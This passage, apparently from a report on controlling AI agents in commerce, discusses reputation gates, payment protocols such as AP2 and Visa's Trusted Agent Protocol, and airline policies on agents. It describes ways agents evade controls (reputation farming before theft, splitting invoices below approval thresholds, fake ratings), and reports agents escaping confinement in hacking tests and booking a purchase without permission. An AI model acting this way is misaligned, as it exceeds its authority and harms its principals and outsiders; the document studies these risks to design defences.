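| 0 | None | Quoting a price from a public description | $0 |
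| 1 | Control of a domain and a few paid jobs for independent customers | Public leaflets | $50 |
| 2 | An identified principal and a current test on technical manuals | Manuals for products already on sale | $400 |
| 3 | The signals for tier 2, a leak test of the current version and an attested network filter | Unpublished specifications, one chapter at a time | $400, with an employee's approval for each manual |

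The caps limit only payments. Escrow would help the manufacturer recover $380 for a worthless translation, but it would not help after a leak, so tier 3 requires more evidence than tier 2 even though both have the same cap.

The gate also needs a rule for alarms. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of jobs, and the monitoring software raises an alarm in 90% of those jobs and in 1% of the good ones. In 10,000 jobs there would be 180 true alarms and 98 false ones, so after an alarm there is a 65% chance that the agent has misbehaved. This justifies stopping the job at once, but a permanent ban should wait until somebody has investigated. Demotion should generally be faster than promotion, because a needless suspension loses an honest agent some business, while a late one can mean the manufacturer loses control of its specifications.

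Revocation requires a clear record of what to revoke. According to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, the World Bank recommends that every grant of authority record the principal, who granted it, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the validity period, the current status and whether the agent can delegate it further. If the record didn't cover delegation, the manufacturer could cancel the translator's access but forget to cancel that of the glossary specialist the translator had brought in.

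How far a revocation reaches depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems run by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The manufacturer can cut off its own agents everywhere in its systems, and a marketplace can suspend a seller for all its buyers. On the open internet, the manufacturer can only keep an agent out of its own systems. In all three settings, revocation cannot recover a file the agent has already sent.

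### Autonomy certificates and adjustable delegation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that a third party issue autonomy certificates. Each would state the highest level of autonomy permitted for an agent with given capabilities in a given environment. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: an operator who directs the work, a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who decides only certain matters, and an observer who can watch and stop the agent.

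*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, leaves more of the decision to whoever delegates the task. An agent with a weak reputation would face low transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong reputation would have looser caps and less oversight. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get narrow permissions only when it needs them, and could lose them immediately if its reputation suddenly fell.

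A certificate is easier for a small manufacturer to use because an expert has already judged the evidence. But the upper limit it sets doesn't depend on the job. An agent certified to work with the user as an observer might suit a lunch menu but be a bad choice for the specifications. Google DeepMind's approach can take the job and recent conduct into account, but it depends on reputation data that somebody may have faked. A buyer could combine the two, treating the certificate as a ceiling and using its own gate to set a level at or below it. Both are proposals, and neither paper shows that its scheme reduces harm in a working market.

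### Exploiting an earned record

A fraudster can do honest work to qualify for one profitable theft. Suppose a new agent completes fifty $1 jobs well. Its beta estimate, the reputation score described earlier, is 51/52, or about 0.98. It then offers to do a $5,000 job for payment in advance, and the buyer expects to save $200 by using it. The expected-loss rule approves the job, because 0.98 × $200 = $196 is more than 0.02 × $5,000 = $100. The agent then disappears with the $5,000 without doing the job.

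The buyer did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong *q*. By cheating on a $1 job, the principal would have gained at most a dollar and lost a useful record, so good conduct on those jobs was weak evidence that it would be honest with $5,000 at stake. The earlier condition for repeated dealing implies that the same principal can benefit from being honest in small jobs and still gain more by stealing in a large one.

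The number of good reviews is therefore a poor basis for a spending limit. If the limit were the total value of jobs completed for independent buyers, this agent could steal at most $50. To raise its limit to $5,000, it would have to complete another $4,950 of honest work. The buyers have to be independent because a fraudster could otherwise pay $4,950 to itself and lose only the fees.

The limit also has to include money already at risk. An agent with a $400 limit and $300 of unfinished work should be able to take on only $100 more. If 20 buyers each apply the $400 limit separately, the agent can collect $8,000 at once. The capacity limits in *AgentValve* are one way to prevent this.

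A fixed threshold also gives attackers a target. If an agent needs a score of 90 to take $5,000 jobs, going from 89 to 90 is worth a lot. On the ERC-8004 registries, a single fake rating was typically enough to reach 90. Raising limits gradually with the score makes each point less valuable.

Attackers can also stay just below a threshold. If payments above $400 need human approval, an agent can split $5,005 into 13 invoices of $385. A limit on total spending over time prevents this. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers developers a payment toolkit with a cap on each payment and a rolling cap on the total. Both are optional, and a per-payment cap set for one currency does not restrict payments in others. Random checks also help. If the manufacturer examines 10% of smaller invoices, it has a 75% chance of examining at least one of the 13.

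### Gates for payments

The best-developed checks on what an agent may do come from payment companies. These checks rely much more on approved identities and limits the customer has signed than on reputation.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) treats the customer's own shopping agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes one mode in which the customer approves the final order and another in which the customer signs limits beforehand and the agent buys on its own.

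1. The agent drafts the limits, such as one Portuguese translation from either of two named sellers, for at most $400.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the limits to an employee, who signs them. They name the agent's key, so nobody without that key can use them.
3. The agent chooses a seller, which signs a statement of the order and its price.
4. The agent signs the order and presents it with the employee's signed limits.
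5. Ordinary code at the seller checks the items, and ordinary code at the payment provider checks the payment.
6. The seller and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* also lets customers set an overall budget for repeated payments. The signed limits should expire as soon as the task allows, and they last one hour in a sample from the AP2 documentation. If a seller is unsure whether an order meets the customer's wishes, it can require the customer to return and approve the order.

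These rules would stop a hijacked agent from paying an unknown company $5,000, but they have two weak points. First, the agent drafts the limits, so an employee who signs without reading them may approve limits that are far too broad. Second, AP2 forbids an agent to reuse signed limits for another purchase unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. A hijacked agent may ignore this rule, so the payment provider still has to keep a running total.

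Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, has a similar structure. The project's own description, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, sets out a credential that links a customer to a payment card for about a year. The customer then signs either a final purchase or the limits on an autonomous one. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent, co-developed with Google* reports that merchants get enough information about an autonomous purchase to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that Mastercard's separate Agent Pay programme registers and authenticates agents before they can transact on its network. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, writes that both AP2 and Verifiable Intent were contributed to the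 alliance.

According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets agents and gives each approved one a key for signing requests. Under Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant's main task is to check that signature, which uses the same underlying standard as Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* says a merchant has to establish that the agent is legitimate, that it acts for a particular authenticated user, and that it has valid instructions to buy. Visa's approval supports only the first of these. An approved agent could still misread its user's wishes, so the protocol also has signatures for recognising the customer and for payment.

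According to Biometric Update, Indicio argues that neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent independently establishes the real-world identity of the person behind the agent. Indicio sells digital credentials, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is sound, because a valid signature shows only that somebody used the customer's key. None of the three schemes shows whether the translator will do good work, so the manufacturer still needs the seller's test results and record.

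### United and Delta

Two US airlines set very different rules for their customers' agents. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned outside AI agents from its website and app unless they have its written permission. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the ban covers searching as well as booking, and applies even if a person supervises the agent. United had not approved any third-party agents at that point. It says it will cancel new bookings by unauthorized agents without notice, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*.

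United gave two main reasons for its ban, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Customers who share their passwords with an agent risk exposing private data and may end up with purchases they didn't want. Agents might also break federal rules, for example at check-in, when passengers have to confirm that their luggage contains no banned items.

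Delta Air Lines lets agents make bookings through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible, according to Biometric Update. According to ConductAtlas' *Delta Terms of Use*, an AI-written summary of changes to the airline's terms, Delta disclaims liability for losses that agents cause, requires customers to cover claims against the airline and reserves the right to refuse any agent. Another clause prohibits bots without written permission, so customers may find it hard to tell what Delta allows. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, says in Asianet Newsable's *DAL Stock Heads For Red Week* that the airline can recognise agents and watches what they do. He calls its approach "a bit more nuanced" than a ban.

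In terms of the expected-loss rule, United refuses agents however high *q* is. Delta accepts more of them by moving much of *L* to the customer. This reduces Delta's share of the loss, but the total stays the same, and a traveller is probably less able than an airline to judge whether an agent is safe. The policy would work better if Delta shared what it learns from monitoring, so that customers could avoid agents that often make mistakes.

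Southwest Airlines' ChatGPT plug-in, launched in October, lets customers search for and compare flights, then sends them to the airline's website to pay. A bad search harms a customer much less than a bad purchase, so it makes sense to require less evidence that an agent is trustworthy before letting it search.

### Gates that exclude rivals

A company that decides which agents may enter can keep out competitors along with criminals. Shortly before the ban, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman." The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United wants to avoid a new intermediary that could become more powerful than search engines and online travel agencies. The president of JetBlue says in Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* that airlines worry AI intermediaries could eventually ask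 for payment.

One company may admit an agent that another blocks. CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it. Security alone could explain the difference if the companies gave Muse different kinds of access, but so could commercial interests. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* describes airlines and booking platforms as split between admitting outside agents and building their own to keep control of customers. A payment network that approves agents could also favour those that use its cards.

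The security reply is serious because an agent with a customer's password can usually do whatever the customer can. Biometric Update describes a hypothetical traveller who gives her household assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night it spends 120,000 miles, and the airline cannot tell whether she, her husband or a hijacker was behind the booking. In one real complaint, Meta employees who tested Muse reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Meta called the problems they described "isolated incidents".

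Shared passwords are dangerous, but that is a reason to give agents credentials with narrow limits, not necessarily to ban them. Passengers could complete check-in themselves. Neither argument justifies banning agents from looking up public fares, although the cost of serving millions of automated searches might. Requiring written permission does not by itself reassure rivals. A gatekeeper could reduce their suspicion by publishing its security requirements, applying them to its own agents too and explaining each refusal.

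For now, excluding AI agents affects few purchases. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, of which agents ordered 500 meals and four rides. The competition problem would grow if people did most of their shopping through agents.

### Earned authority and least authority

People who design gates disagree about whether a good record should give an agent more authority. Supporters of earned authority want permissions to expand as evidence accumulates, while supporters of least authority would give an agent only the permissions its current task needs, whatever its score.

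One argument for letting agents earn authority is that supervising them takes time. If an employee spends two minutes approving each of 200 small jobs a day, approvals take almost seven hours. An agent that has done thousands of these jobs well could reasonably do the next one without approval. It is also hard to know in advance what information an agent will need for a task. Chapter 3 of the manual may refer to a table in chapter 9, so the agent has to request access to that chapter too. An employee who has to answer fifty such requests may start approving them all by habit.

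Under the expected-loss rule, a better score can never justify access that the task doesn't need, which is the argument for least authority. If the translator needs only chapter 3, access to the rest of the file server brings no benefit, so *B* = 0. Even with *q* = 99.9%, a possible loss of $10,000 gives an expected loss of $10, with no benefit to offset it.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, takes a position between the two that he calls "bounded autonomy". He argues for widening the range of actions people can safely delegate, without maximising an agent's discretion. Under this approach, a good record could qualify an agent for more kinds of task, each with its own narrow permissions.

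Whether an agent should get more authority depends largely on how well its past conduct predicts how it would use that authority. Past work is often a good predictor of skill, because an agent that has handled a hundred technical chapters will probably handle the next one if its software stays the same. It is a weaker predictor of honesty, since greater authority makes cheating more profitable. An ordinary work record is almost useless for predicting resistance to hijacking if none of the documents contained an attack.

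The incidents of 2026 challenge both sides. In the cybersecurity tests described earlier, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Both developers were well known, and a perfect identity check would have confirmed who made the models but not predicted what they would do.

The incidents count against any access rule that treats a developer's name as a record of good conduct. Supporters of earned authority can fairly reply that a name is not a record, and that nobody gave these agents access to the outside systems based on past behaviour. But a long record of ordinary work would not have been much better evidence, because these tests asked the agents to hack.

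Least authority also failed in these incidents, because the barriers the developers meant to confine the agents did not hold. A narrow permission protects outsiders only if the software around the agent enforces it, so somebody has to attack that software before deployment and watch for escapes afterwards. The incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they do not show how often agents in ordinary commercial use exceed their authority.

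Least authority still helps when a prediction about an agent is wrong, because a working barrier limits the damage whatever caused the misconduct. The manufacturer could use a translator's record to decide whether an employee has to approve each new manual. But even after 300 good jobs, the translator should get only one chapter at a time, in a workspace that cannot send files elsewhere.
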